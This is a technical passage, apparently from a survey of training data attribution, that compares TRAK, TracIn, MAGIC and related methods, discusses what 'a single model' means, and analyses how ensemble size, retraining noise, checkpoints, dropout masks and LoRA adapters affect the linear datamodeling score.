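Park and colleagues designed TRAK, introduced the LDS and ran the comparison. They developed TRAK mainly on CIFAR-2, so the results there may partly reflect tuning. On CIFAR-10, they also used the LDS to choose how strongly to threshold TRAK's scores, though only with models they had already trained to compute those scores. TracIn had no comparable tuning step.

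Other choices less clearly favoured TRAK. For QNLI, TRAK's developers removed a function near BERT's output that squashes large values, because this made the outputs easier to predict and raised the LDS. But they also trained BERT with SGD instead of the usual AdamW, which should have suited TracIn. And tuning is unlikely to raise the LDS from 0.056 to 0.271, since taking out the inverse matrix is the one change that removes most of TRAK's advantage.

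"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" argues that the LDS is better than the alternatives. Judging the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and images that look alike don't necessarily influence each other. Comparing scores with true leave-one-out effects or Shapley values takes too much computation on large problems. Finding wrong labels is useful, but success may depend on peculiarities of the task, as the self-influence test showed for TracIn. The LDS measures how well a method predicts what the model would do with different training data, and it works for any model output.

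That is a good argument if the aim is prediction, but it is less fair to TracIn, which Garima and colleagues designed to divide credit for a past training run. A low LDS shows that TracIn's scores poorly predict what would happen after changing the data, which is what many people use them for. It doesn't show that TracIn's account of the past run is wrong.

Other researchers have since adopted the metric. Vary and colleagues call it a standard for evaluating attribution methods, and Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) include it in *Bergson*, their open-source attribution library. Another library, dattri, also includes the metric. It implements both TracIn and TRAK and has benchmarks on images, audio and text with models up to the size of GPT-2. For models too large to retrain many times, Bergson instead offers a fact-retrieval test, which has the limitation seen in the mT5 experiment.

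The metric's wide use doesn't by itself confirm the ranking. Vary and colleagues ran both methods on QNLI under more balanced conditions than the 2023 comparison, with 400 random halves, 20 retrained models for each, and 20 training runs for TracIn instead of one. They also ran both on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with GPT-2. But they aimed to reduce the number of retrainings the LDS requires, and they don't conclude which method is better. The accuracy test by Quirke and colleagues covers MAGIC and three other methods, but not TRAK or TracIn.

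The 2023 ranking doesn't hold everywhere. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that, in document-level tests on language models, TRAK averages 0.00, TracIn 0.05 and TracIn with cosines 0.15. Increasing TRAK's projection to 126,976 dimensions left its average at 0.00, as did applying it layer by layer. Plain TracIn barely beats TRAK, so these results only weakly support TracIn, but they are a good reason not to assume that TRAK's advantage on image classifiers and BERT carries over to language models that generate text.

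## Three things "a single model" can mean

"A single model" can mean a file of weights, the training run that produced the file, or one of the many models that the same procedure could have produced. It is therefore ambiguous to call TracIn the method for a single model, even though it works with one training run and TRAK usually needs several. For a strictly convex loss, the choice of meaning makes no difference, because every run that converges ends at the same minimum. For a deep network, the choice determines which calculations are possible and what a correct score is.

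### What the investigator has

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three situations. The investigator has the training data in all of them.

Someone with the training algorithm and enough computing power can train many models, with and without chosen examples, and the resulting scores describe the algorithm. Someone with the checkpoints of one run and details such as its learning rates can trace how that run developed. Someone with only the final weights can compute gradients at those weights but can't see how training reached them. People who download a model from a platform such as Hugging Face are usually in this last situation, and so is an investigator who has the training code but lacks the computing power to run it.

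*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) suggests a substitute for investigators who know the whole training procedure but want to avoid the computation. They can take gradients from an untrained network of the same design or, for a fine-tuned model, from the public model it started from. The paper concedes that this departs from the theory behind influence functions, which assumes a trained model. The substitute also leaves the model under investigation out of the calculation, so two models fine-tuned from the same weights on the same data would get identical scores even if they behaved differently.

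### Two questions about different data

A person's access to a model limits what they can compute, but it doesn't determine what they should try to find out. The average-model question is how models trained by this procedure would behave on average if the training data were different. The LDS tests answers to this question, since its target is the expected output over random seeds. The single-model question is how this particular model would have behaved if the training data had been different and all the training randomness had stayed the same.

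*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) sets out the single-model question and proposes a method of the same name, which answers it by differentiating through the whole training run. Wang and colleagues had earlier asked a narrower version, about dropping an example from one step of a run. If training goes through the data only once, as it often does for large language models, the two versions are the same because each example is used in only one step.

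Ilyas and Engstrom's argument starts from the error of a prediction. Let $w$ be a list with one number per training example, 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Let $F(w)$ be the output of a model trained on that data, and $\hat F(w)$ an attribution method's prediction of it. Two runs with the same $w$ can give different outputs, so $F(w)$ is random. The expected squared error is

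$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat F(w)-F(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat F(w)-\mathbb{E}[F(w)]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(F(w)-\mathbb{E}[F(w)])^2\big].$$

This follows from writing the error as the gap between the prediction and the average output, minus the gap between the actual output and the average output. Squaring gives the two terms above and a cross term, which averages to zero because the actual outputs' deviations from their average cancel out.

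A better method can shrink the first term, which Ilyas and Engstrom call the reducible error. The second is irreducible because it depends only on how much the runs vary. Suppose that runs on some dataset give log-odds of 1 or 3, each half of the time. The best prediction from the data alone is 2, and its expected squared error is 1, all of it irreducible. A prediction of 2.5 has an expected squared error of 1.25, of which 0.25 is reducible.

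The irreducible part can be large. Measurements by Vary and colleagues on random halves of the data imply that, for a typical test example, the seed accounts for about 77% of the variance in a single run's output on CIFAR-10, 28% on WikiText-2 and 16% on QNLI. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect answer to the average-model question would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the outputs of single runs. The best possible correlation is lower for smaller changes to the data. If the effects of examples are additive and the noise stays the same, removing a random 1% of the images instead of half makes the variance due to the data about 25 times smaller, which lowers the best possible correlation to about 0.11.

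Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by changing the problem. They fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, so each $w$ leads to exactly one model. The average output then equals the actual output, so the variance is zero and any remaining error comes from the method. Removing an example means setting its weight to 0 and leaving every batch otherwise unchanged.

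The output can still be hard to predict. Jordan found that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement as a new seed. Removing one example could do the same. The single-model question would have a definite answer even then, but finding it would require retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, which roughly means that doubling a small change in an example's weight should double the change in the output. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no method that adds up scores can predict well for those routines. Small changes to the routine often fix the problem. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

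### From one model to the average

A perfect answer to the single-model question also answers the average-model question. If a method can predict exactly what each seed would give on a new dataset, averaging its predictions over seeds gives the average output. But a method that predicts only the average can't tell you what each seed would give. Suppose removing a picture raises the log-odds by 1.2 under one seed and lowers them by 0.8 under another. The average change is +0.2, but you can't work out either individual change from that figure, or even tell that they have opposite signs.

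Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried an approximate version of this averaging. They trained a small network many times to predict the strength of concrete. For each run, they estimated how the network would have turned out without part of the data by tracing the effect of a small change in the examples' weights through every training step. Both on average and as a distribution, the estimated outputs were closer than the original networks' outputs to those of networks retrained without the data. Estimates for individual runs therefore also show how the data affects the spread between runs, which an average leaves out.

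This argument for ranking the questions by difficulty applies to perfect answers. A poor single-model method can make the same mistake under every seed, and averaging across seeds won't remove it.

The table lists what each method requires and what its designers wanted it to estimate.

| Method | What it requires | What it aims to estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datamodels | Thousands of trained models | Average-model question |
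| TRAK with an ensemble | Several trained models | Average-model question |
| Retraining with a fixed seed | Training code, seed and data order | Single-model question |
| MAGIC | The same, with smooth training | Single-model question |
| TracInCP | Checkpoints of one run | Credit for what happened in that run |
| Influence functions | Final weights | Removal, if the loss has a single minimum |
| Further training | Final weights | Sensitivity of the finished model |

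TracIn uses a single training run but doesn't answer the single-model question, because removing an example changes every later step of training, as *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) also notes.

### Two runs that disagree about an image

Suppose two networks train on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with different seeds. Network A correctly labels a test photograph as a ship, and network B labels it as a truck. Such disagreements can be common. For the image that Jordan's networks labelled correctly in 36.2% of runs, exactly one of two random runs would be right about 46% of the time.

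TracIn would produce a separate list for each network. B's list might contain truck pictures whose gradients at its checkpoints pushed it towards the mistake, while A's might contain ships. The lists would help describe how each prediction developed. But both networks trained on the same pictures, so a difference between the lists doesn't reflect a difference in the data.

An ensemble of TRAK models would produce one list for both networks, estimating which pictures raise or lower the log-odds of "ship" on average. This helps in deciding what data to add to make the mistake rarer, but it wouldn't show what happened in B. TRAK also averages over training sets as well as seeds. Park and colleagues point out that a score from one model is specific to one training set, so their random halves also approximate an example's average leave-one-out effect over many such sets.

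Retraining with B's seed can test whether B's mistake depended on particular training pictures. If repeating B's run without fifty of the truck pictures produces a model that labels the photograph as a ship, then the mistake depended on those fifty. Removing the same pictures from A's run might change nothing.

None of the three would explain why A and B disagree, because the disagreement comes from randomness in training. Investigating it would require varying that randomness instead of the data, for instance by training a model with A's starting weights and B's data order.

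### Is an arbitrary data order worth holding fixed?

One objection to the single-model question is that its answer depends on B's arbitrary data order. Another order might have made the fifty truck pictures irrelevant. Panda and colleagues argue that if scores change from run to run, they don't guarantee that removing an influential example will have a predictable effect. They would call an example influential only if one can distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it, despite the noise of training.

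Their own illustration also counts against relying on averages alone. In it, removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point but only in a tenth of runs, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain once should remove the first example, since removing the second will probably make no difference. But someone who will train ten models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten gets the 1-point gain.

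The reply to the objection is that audits and disputes concern one actual model. If a lender's network rejects a loan application because of faulty training records, the applicant wants to know what that network would have decided if it had been trained without those records. The average decision of networks the lender never used doesn't answer that question. Other causal questions work the same way. Whether better brakes would have prevented a particular crash depends on the weather that day, even though the weather was also a matter of chance.

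The order of the data can also have a systematic effect. Wang and colleagues estimated the influence of each batch on the final loss of Pythia-410M, a small language model, after training on 1% of the Pile. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. Choosing better data only during the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout. An example's effect therefore depends partly on its place in the order, at least in a run that sees each text once.

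Fixing the seed also saves a lot of retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one example's average leave-one-out influence with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ requires training on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, so halving $\sigma$ takes four times as many. With the randomness fixed, retraining once without the example gives its exact influence on the existing model.

The reply is convincing for questions about the past, but the objection holds for decisions about the next model. Someone cleaning a dataset before retraining has no reason to care how the old data order affected the previous model. To cover both cases, an auditor could reasonably repeat the removal with the original seed and then with a few others. If the effect appears only with the original seed, the finding is true of the deployed model but is a poor reason to delete the data.

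### Further training as a standard of truth

Repeating a training run requires its code, seed and data order, and someone who has downloaded the weights usually has none of these. Wei and colleagues argue that without them one can't measure how much an example contributed, so they measure how sensitive the finished model is to the example. They do this by training the model further from its final weights, with and without the example.

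Two corrections are necessary. Most networks haven't fully converged, so further training changes their predictions even when no example is left out. Suppose a test example has a loss of 0.50, which falls to 0.42 after further training on all the data and to 0.45 after further training without example $i$. Leaving out $i$ raises the loss by 0.03, the difference between 0.45 and 0.42. Comparing 0.45 with the original 0.50 would wrongly suggest that leaving out $i$ lowers the loss.

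The other correction is for the random order of the data during further training. With $\theta^f$ for the final weights, $\Delta\theta$ for the change from further training, $\mathcal{D}$ for the training set and $\xi$ for the random order, the true score of example $i$ for an output $g$ is

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[g(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D}_{-i},\xi))-g(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi))\big].$$

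The score averages only over the randomness of the extra training. Every run starts from the same final weights, so the score still concerns one model. But those weights already contain whatever the network learned from $i$, so the score is not an answer to the single-model question.

Gradient methods follow from this standard if the extra training is short. Approximate the training loss near $\theta^f$ by a straight line, and add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$ that keeps the change small. The best change is then $-1/\lambda$ times the total gradient. Leaving out example $i$ removes its gradient from the total, which shifts the weights by $\nabla L(z_i)/\lambda$. The estimated effect on the test loss is

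$$\hat a_i=\frac1\lambda\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla L(z_i).$$

This is TracInCP using only the last checkpoint, with $1/\lambda$ in place of the learning rate. Approximating the loss with a quadratic instead brings in the Hessian and gives influence functions with damping. The single-model version of TRAK belongs to the same family. None of this requires the loss to be convex.

### How well the approximations did

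Wei and colleagues tested the approximations on six tasks. The FICO data covers credit risk, and the Folktables task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. SST-2 contains film-review phrases labelled positive or negative. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Task | Network | Original epochs | Maximum further epochs | Examples left out in turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
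| Concrete strength | Two hidden layers | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Energy efficiency | Two hidden layers | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| FICO | Two hidden layers | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Folktables | Two hidden layers | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 19 | 1 | 50 |

They repeated the further training with 100 data orders for each example. For BERT alone, that took 5,000 runs of about 12 minutes each, or about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. They then measured the cosine similarity between the true scores and each method's estimates. A value of 1 means the two agree except for their overall scale.

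The plain gradient dot product started with some of the highest similarities of any method, but these fell as further training continued. Dividing by the gradients' lengths generally made the match worse. For influence functions that solved for the inverse Hessian step by step, similarities fell less over longer training but never matched the dot product's best results. DataInf, a faster influence-function method, gave almost the same scores as the dot product, with a similarity typically above 0.95. TRAK with a single model approximated further training poorly. Wei and colleagues point out that TRAK normally relies on an ensemble and that its good results are on the LDS, which tests retraining rather than further training.

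*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split that neither training noise nor approximation error could explain. The experiment used logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, so each quantity could be calculated accurately. Ranking training examples by the effect of one gradient step gave nearly the same order as using five steps. The one-step ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from influence functions, which describe what happens if the model settles at a new minimum. Dot products and influence functions can therefore disagree even if both are accurate, because they describe different amounts of further training.

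For the same reason, the dot product's early success is weaker evidence than it looks. The dot product is the first-order effect of a small training step, so it should match a standard that consists of a few small steps. Even so, all the methods had much lower similarities on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On SST-2, almost all of the true scores were close to zero, and the same two training phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", were the most influential for nearly every test phrase. These phrases seem to matter for judging sentiment in general, so they explain little about any one prediction.

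Averaging over data orders brought the true scores closer to the estimates in every case, and 10 or 20 orders gave most of the improvement. On the concrete and energy tasks, Wei and colleagues also compared the estimates with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and found almost no relation. Someone who computes gradients at the final weights may learn how a little more training would change the model, but shouldn't expect to learn how it would have turned out without an example.

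To support further training as a standard, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the examples under study and checked whether the scores from further training could separate them from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.995 on SST-2, 0.758 on FICO and 0.627 on Folktables. The last result is weak, and finding wrong labels is a poor test of attribution. It is also unclear how long the further training should last, because too little may have no measurable effect and too much produces a different model.

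A more basic problem is that a model may have learned an example so well that leaving it out of further training changes almost nothing. Briefly training the model further without one of the 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes, for instance, would probably not have revealed that zero's importance, just as the gradient methods did not.

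## What averaging over many models adds

TRAK's accuracy depends heavily on how many models it averages. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. These figures come from separate experiments whose settings may differ, but projection dimension can't explain the rise, because the single-model test used 4,000 dimensions and an ensemble using only 2,000 dimensions still scored 0.499.

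A larger ensemble also makes a higher projection dimension worthwhile. With 100 models on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.308 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.355 with 4,000, and Park and colleagues found on CIFAR-2 that the best dimension rises with the number of models. A low dimension makes the scores less noisy but discards information. Averaging also reduces the noise, so there is less reason to use a low dimension when there are many models.

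### Noise in the scores

Vary and colleagues describe how the LDS should grow with the size of the ensemble. Take one test example. For each subset $S$ of the training data, an attribution method predicts the model's output by adding up scores. Call each separate set of scores a member of the ensemble, and write the prediction of member $e$ as

$$g_e(S)=G(S)+\gamma_e(S).$$

Here $G(S)$ is the method's average prediction over all its randomness, and $\gamma_e(S)$ is the noise in member $e$. The noise comes from the starting weights and data order of the model used to compute the scores, and in TRAK also from the random projection. Averaging $E$ independent members leaves $G$ unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by $E$.

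Let $c$ be the variance of the noise across subsets divided by the variance of $G$. The variance of the averaged prediction is then $1+c/E$ times the variance of $G$. The noise has nothing to do with the outputs of the retrained models, so it doesn't change the covariance with them. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, which gives

$$\rho_E=\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/E}},$$

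where $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation that an infinitely large ensemble would reach. The table shows how much of it a finite ensemble keeps, for two invented values of $c$.

| Models averaged | Noisy scores, $c$ = 25 | Steadier scores, $c$ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 71% |
| 5 | 41% | 91% |
| 25 | 71% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 99.5% |

TRAK resembles the noisy case. The CIFAR-2 results for one model and for 100 imply a $c$ of about 39. With that value, the formula predicts an LDS of 0.205 for five models, and Park and colleagues measured 0.203. That agreement is closer than one should expect, because the experiments differ. The formula also describes averaging finished scores, whereas TRAK averages the two parts of its score separately. If the estimate is roughly right, an infinite ensemble would score about 0.61 on the same test, and 100 models already reach most of that score.

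The formula also limits how much averaging can raise the LDS. However noisy the scores are, averaging over $E$ models can't multiply the LDS by more than $\sqrt{E}$, which is 10 for 100 models. One of Park and colleagues' results exceeds this limit. With last-layer features, a single model scored 0.006, while 100 models scored between 0.120 and 0.198, depending on the dataset. The 0.006 is so close to zero that it could easily be off by a factor of two or more, but TRAK's separate averaging may also do more than reduce noise. Vary and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a group of models, combined in TRAK's own way, as one member.

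They tested the formula on ensembles of TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC, a form of influence functions that approximates the curvature layer by layer. They used two members to forecast the LDS of larger ensembles. The forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. They tested TracIn only on the two text tasks. On CIFAR-10, TRAK with one model per member was so noisy that the forecast had to start from five members instead of two.

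Estimating $c$ doesn't require retraining on subsets, because the prediction for a subset is a sum of scores. Suppose the difference between two members' predictions has a variance of 5 across subsets. The noise variance of one member is half of that, 2.5. If the average of the two predictions has a variance of 1.5, then 1.25 of it is leftover noise and 0.25 is signal, so $c$ is $2.5/0.25=10$. Going from two members to 20 would then multiply the LDS by $\sqrt{(1+10/2)/(1+10/20)}=2$. When the scores are noisy, small errors can change the estimate of $c$ a lot, because the signal variance is the difference between two similar numbers. If the variance of the average were 1.65 instead of 1.5, $c$ would be 6.25.

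This makes a small pilot useful even for a model too large for an LDS test. The pilot can show how much more accurate a bigger ensemble would be than the current one, but not whether either is accurate enough to be useful.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The value $\rho_\infty$ is below 1 if the average prediction $G$ is itself wrong about how the output varies between subsets. This part of the error is bias, and more models don't reduce it. (A bias that merely shifts or rescales all the predictions does no harm, since the LDS only uses their order.)

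TracIn leaves out the inverse matrix, which biases its scores, and noise is an unlikely alternative explanation for its low LDS on CIFAR-2. If noise alone kept TracIn below TRAK with 100 runs each, TracIn's $c$ would have to be above 8,000, and a single run would score around 0.006. That is hard to believe because TracIn scored 0.077 with one run on QNLI, though QNLI is a different task.

TRAK has its own biases, such as the error from linearising the network. Part of that error may vary with the random seed and average out across models, but the part that comes from TRAK's formula remains.

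Assuming the wrong optimiser is another source of bias. In their AdamW experiments, Deng and colleagues divided the error of a method that follows the training run into three parts. One part came from assuming SGD when the model had trained with AdamW, and another from the first-order approximation. The rest, which was consistently small, came from higher-order terms and small numerical differences between repeated computations. The share due to the wrong optimiser grew as the learning rate fell and was larger for examples used near the end of training. An ensemble of AdamW runs scored with an SGD formula would have this error in every member, but correcting the formula removes it without extra training.

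### Why each model needs its own inverse

It also matters when the averaging happens. TRAK applies its inverse matrix within each model and averages afterwards. When Park and colleagues instead averaged the models' kernels (the tables of dot products between examples' gradients) on CIFAR-2 and then applied the formula once to the average, the LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.120. Averaging the finished scores, without TRAK's separate treatment of the two parts, gave 0.416.

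A small example shows how this can go wrong. Two models have one weight each, and the test example is identical to training example A.

| | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | Score of A | Score of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average of the scores | – | – | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Score from the averaged kernel | – | – | 1 | 0 |

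(The scores leave out the factor $1-p_i$.) In each model, A and B act on the same weight and share the credit almost equally. The averaged kernel has dot products of 1 for A with itself, 0.95 for A with B and 0.905 for B with itself. No single weight can produce these three numbers, so they require two-dimensional gradients, such as (1, 0) for A and (0.95, 0.05) for B. The small second component exists only because the models differ. The inverse magnifies it until A and B look like unrelated examples, and A gets all the credit.

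The same thing probably happened on CIFAR-2, which has 10,000 training images. One model's kernel with 2,000 projected dimensions can describe at most 2,000 independent directions, but the average of five such kernels can describe 10,000, one for each image. As when projecting to too many dimensions, similar examples then no longer share credit. Park and colleagues conclude more generally that a trained network behaves more like an ensemble of different linear models than like one linear model with an averaged kernel.

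### Noise in the retrained models

Noise in the retrained models also lowers the measured LDS. The formula for this effect has the same form as the one for the scores, with $R$, the number of retrained models per subset, in place of $E$ and the ratio $\lambda$ in place of $c$. The table shows the share of the true correlation that a test would measure at each task's median $\lambda$.

| Retrained models per subset | CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ = 3.43 | WikiText-2, $\lambda$ = 0.39 | QNLI, $\lambda$ = 0.19 |
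| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| 2 | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| 5 | 77% | 96% | 98% |
| 20 | 92% | 99% | 99.5% |

The text models probably vary less because each run fine-tunes the same pretrained weights, while the CIFAR-10 networks start from scratch.

Noise in the scores is a defect because it affects anyone who uses them. Noise in the retrained models doesn't affect the scores, but it makes a method look worse than it is at predicting average behaviour. To predict one particular model, a method also has to account for the variation between seeds, unless the test holds the seed fixed.

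The simple remedy is to retrain more models per subset, but a fixed budget then covers fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues prove that, with the best balance between models per subset and number of subsets, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the total number of retrainings. Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many retrainings.

Their correction needs only two retrained models per subset. The difference between the two gives an estimate of the noise variance, which is averaged over all the subsets and then subtracted. On CIFAR-10, with the variance due to the subsets set to 1, the average of two models has a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.72. Subtracting the noise leaves 1, so a measured correlation of 0.30 becomes $0.30\times\sqrt{2.72}=0.49$. With this correction, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as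 many retrainings. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from two models per subset had much less bias than a plain average over 20.

Comparing a new method with published results may require the ordinary, uncorrected score with five models per subset. One can reconstruct this score from two models per subset by estimating the noise-free correlation and then reducing it by the amount that noise would with five models. Across the three tasks, this matched the accuracy of the usual procedure while using 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings.

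Vary and colleagues also correct an error that comes from using few subsets. With $M$ subsets, the measured Spearman correlation differs on average from the true value $\rho$ by $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$. Here $\tau$ is the true Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs of subsets that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. When $\rho$ is 0.30, $\tau$ is typically about 0.20, so the measured value is on average about 0.06 too low with four subsets and 0.003 too low with the 100 that Park and colleagues used.

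With this correction, four subsets were enough to estimate the LDS of a TRAK ensemble on CIFAR-10 to within about 3.2%, and 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without the correction. The four-subset result is less impressive than it sounds, because it required 160 retrained models, 40 for each subset. The experiment also averaged over 2,000 test images, which helps a lot when there are few subsets.

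These corrections assume that the models behind the scores and the retrained models use different random seeds. The noise formulas apply to ordinary correlation, and converting the result to rank correlation assumes that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. The conversion's average error was below 0.006 in each of the 220 settings tested, though WikiText-2 departed visibly from a normal distribution. Vary and colleagues have released the outputs of their retrained models, including 12,000 networks for CIFAR-10, so testing a new method on these tasks may require no retraining.

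### Checkpoints and shorter training

Corrections to the LDS make an ensemble easier to evaluate, but they don't reduce the training it needs. One way to train less is to take several checkpoints from each run. Park and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, keeping the total at 100 checkpoints.

| Training runs | LDS with 100 checkpoints |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.350 |
| 6 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.329 |

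Five runs took a twentieth of the training and kept 93% of the LDS. The amount of gradient computation was the same in every row because TRAK computes gradients for each checkpoint.

The table doesn't go below five runs, so it doesn't show how well a single run would do. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, using TRAK on a small network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. One checkpoint gave an LDS of 0.122. Three checkpoints from the same run gave 0.170 and five gave 0.188, while three separate runs gave 0.217 and five gave 0.275.

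The separate runs behave as Vary and colleagues' formula predicts for very noisy scores. The LDS grows with the square root of the number of models, and 0.122 times the square root of 5 is 0.273. Checkpoints of one run do worse because they share starting weights and much of their history, so their noise is partly the same. If the noise in any two members has correlation $r$, averaging $E$ of them multiplies the noise variance by

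$$r+\frac{1-r}{E}$$

instead of $1/E$, and this never falls below $r$. The results for three and for five checkpoints both fit an $r$ of about 0.27. In that case, no number of checkpoints from this run would raise the LDS above roughly 0.23, which is less than five separate runs achieved. That is a rough extrapolation from three measurements on one small network, but it suggests that the good results with five runs don't carry over to one.

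Another way to save is to stop training early. With 100 models and 1,000 projected dimensions on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found the following.

| Epochs of training | LDS | Share of the 25-epoch LDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

Stopping after 15 epochs saves 40% of the training and loses only 5% of the LDS. Stopping after five looks less attractive, because it takes as much training as 20 full-length runs. In Park and colleagues' other CIFAR-10 experiments, 20 full-length runs also reached about two thirds of the LDS of 100 such runs (0.271 against 0.413), and they would need only a fifth of the gradient computation.

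*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* applied TRAK to untrained, randomly initialised networks, including a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-2. The scores were still informative, and they improved as the ensemble grew. Averages over untrained networks can reflect only the data and the network's design, so some of what a TRAK ensemble measures must come from these rather than from what the models learned.

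### Dropout and LoRA ensembles

Deng, Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to get many ensemble members from one trained model. The first uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Deng and colleagues leave it on, at a rate of 10%, and draw several random masks. Each mask switches off different units and so gives slightly different gradients. The masks require no further training or extra copies of the weights.

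In TRAK, each dropout mask also came with a new random projection. To separate the two effects, TRAK repeated the experiment with new projections but without dropout. The table gives results for the digit network, including the checkpoint results above.

| Members of the ensemble | Training runs | Copies of the weights | Sets of scores | LDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One final model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.122 |
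| Five checkpoints | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.188 |
| One model, 25 projections | 1 | 1 | 25 | 0.217 |
| Five models | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.275 |
| One model, 25 masks | 1 | 1 | 25 | 0.316 |
| Five checkpoints, 25 masks each | 1 | 5 | 125 | 0.373 |
| Five models, 25 projections each | 5 | 5 | 125 | 0.413 |
| Five models, 25 masks each | 5 | 5 | 125 | 0.502 |

One model with 25 masks did better than five separate models without masks. But the new projections alone accounted for about half of the gain from masks with one model and about 60% with five, so much of the noise in TRAK's scores here came from the projection rather than from training. Going from 10 projections to 25 raised the single-model LDS only from 0.210 to 0.217, so almost all the remaining noise had other sources. A ridge term in the inverse might reduce some of the projection noise with less computation, but these experiments didn't use one.

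Dropout itself contributes something. On the digit network, one model with dropout masks matched ten separate models for both influence functions and the plain gradient dot product, and the paper's implementations of these two methods use no random projection. Separate runs still help. With 25 masks each, five separately trained models scored 0.502, compared with 0.373 for five checkpoints of one run.

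The paper reports that five models with masks beat 25 separate models on the digit and CIFAR-2 tasks, which cuts training and storage by 80%. For a small model that generates piano music, one model with masks beat ten. But scoring takes longer, because the gradients for every training example have to be computed again for each mask. A faster version uses the masked networks only for the factor $1-p_i$, which doesn't require gradients, and takes the gradients from the unmasked network. It was about as accurate as the full version and cut scoring time roughly in half, but it used much more memory because it kept intermediate results. With 25 masks, peak memory on the digit network rose from 342 megabytes to 4,787.

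All these LDS values come from 50 random halves of the data, with one model retrained on each, so noise in the retrained models probably lowers them. The noise affects every row of the table alike, so it shouldn't change which ensemble scores higher unless the difference is small.

The second proposal uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training only small added matrices, called adapters. Deng and colleagues trained the music model once for ten epochs, then trained several adapters for ten more, each on a random half of the data. One base model with three adapters was about as accurate as five separate models. It needed 78% less training time, 61% less scoring time, and storage for 13.4 million weights instead of 65.6 million. Unlike dropout, LoRA reduced all three, but they tested it only on this model.

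Adapters that share a base model have the same weakness as checkpoints of one run, because they all share any noise the base introduces. This matters less if the base model is fixed and the question concerns only the fine-tuning data. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses LoRA ensembles in that situation to choose examples for fine-tuning a language model. It also uses the disagreement that averaging would hide, by giving less weight to examples whose gradients still vary widely between adapters late in training.

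## How accurate the methods are on one particular model

Adding more models to a TRAK ensemble brings its scores closer to the average behaviour of a training procedure, but not to the behaviour of one existing network. Ilyas and Engstrom tested how well methods predict the behaviour of a single model. They trained a model, then retrained it without a random 1% of the training examples, keeping the same starting weights and data order. They used each method to predict the new loss on a test example.
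Repeating this for many random subsets gives an LDS that compares the predictions with outputs of single retrained models instead of averages over seeds.

| Model | Training data | Test examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 images |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 chunks of Wikipedia text | 50 chunks |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 270,000 instructions with answers | 32 exam questions |

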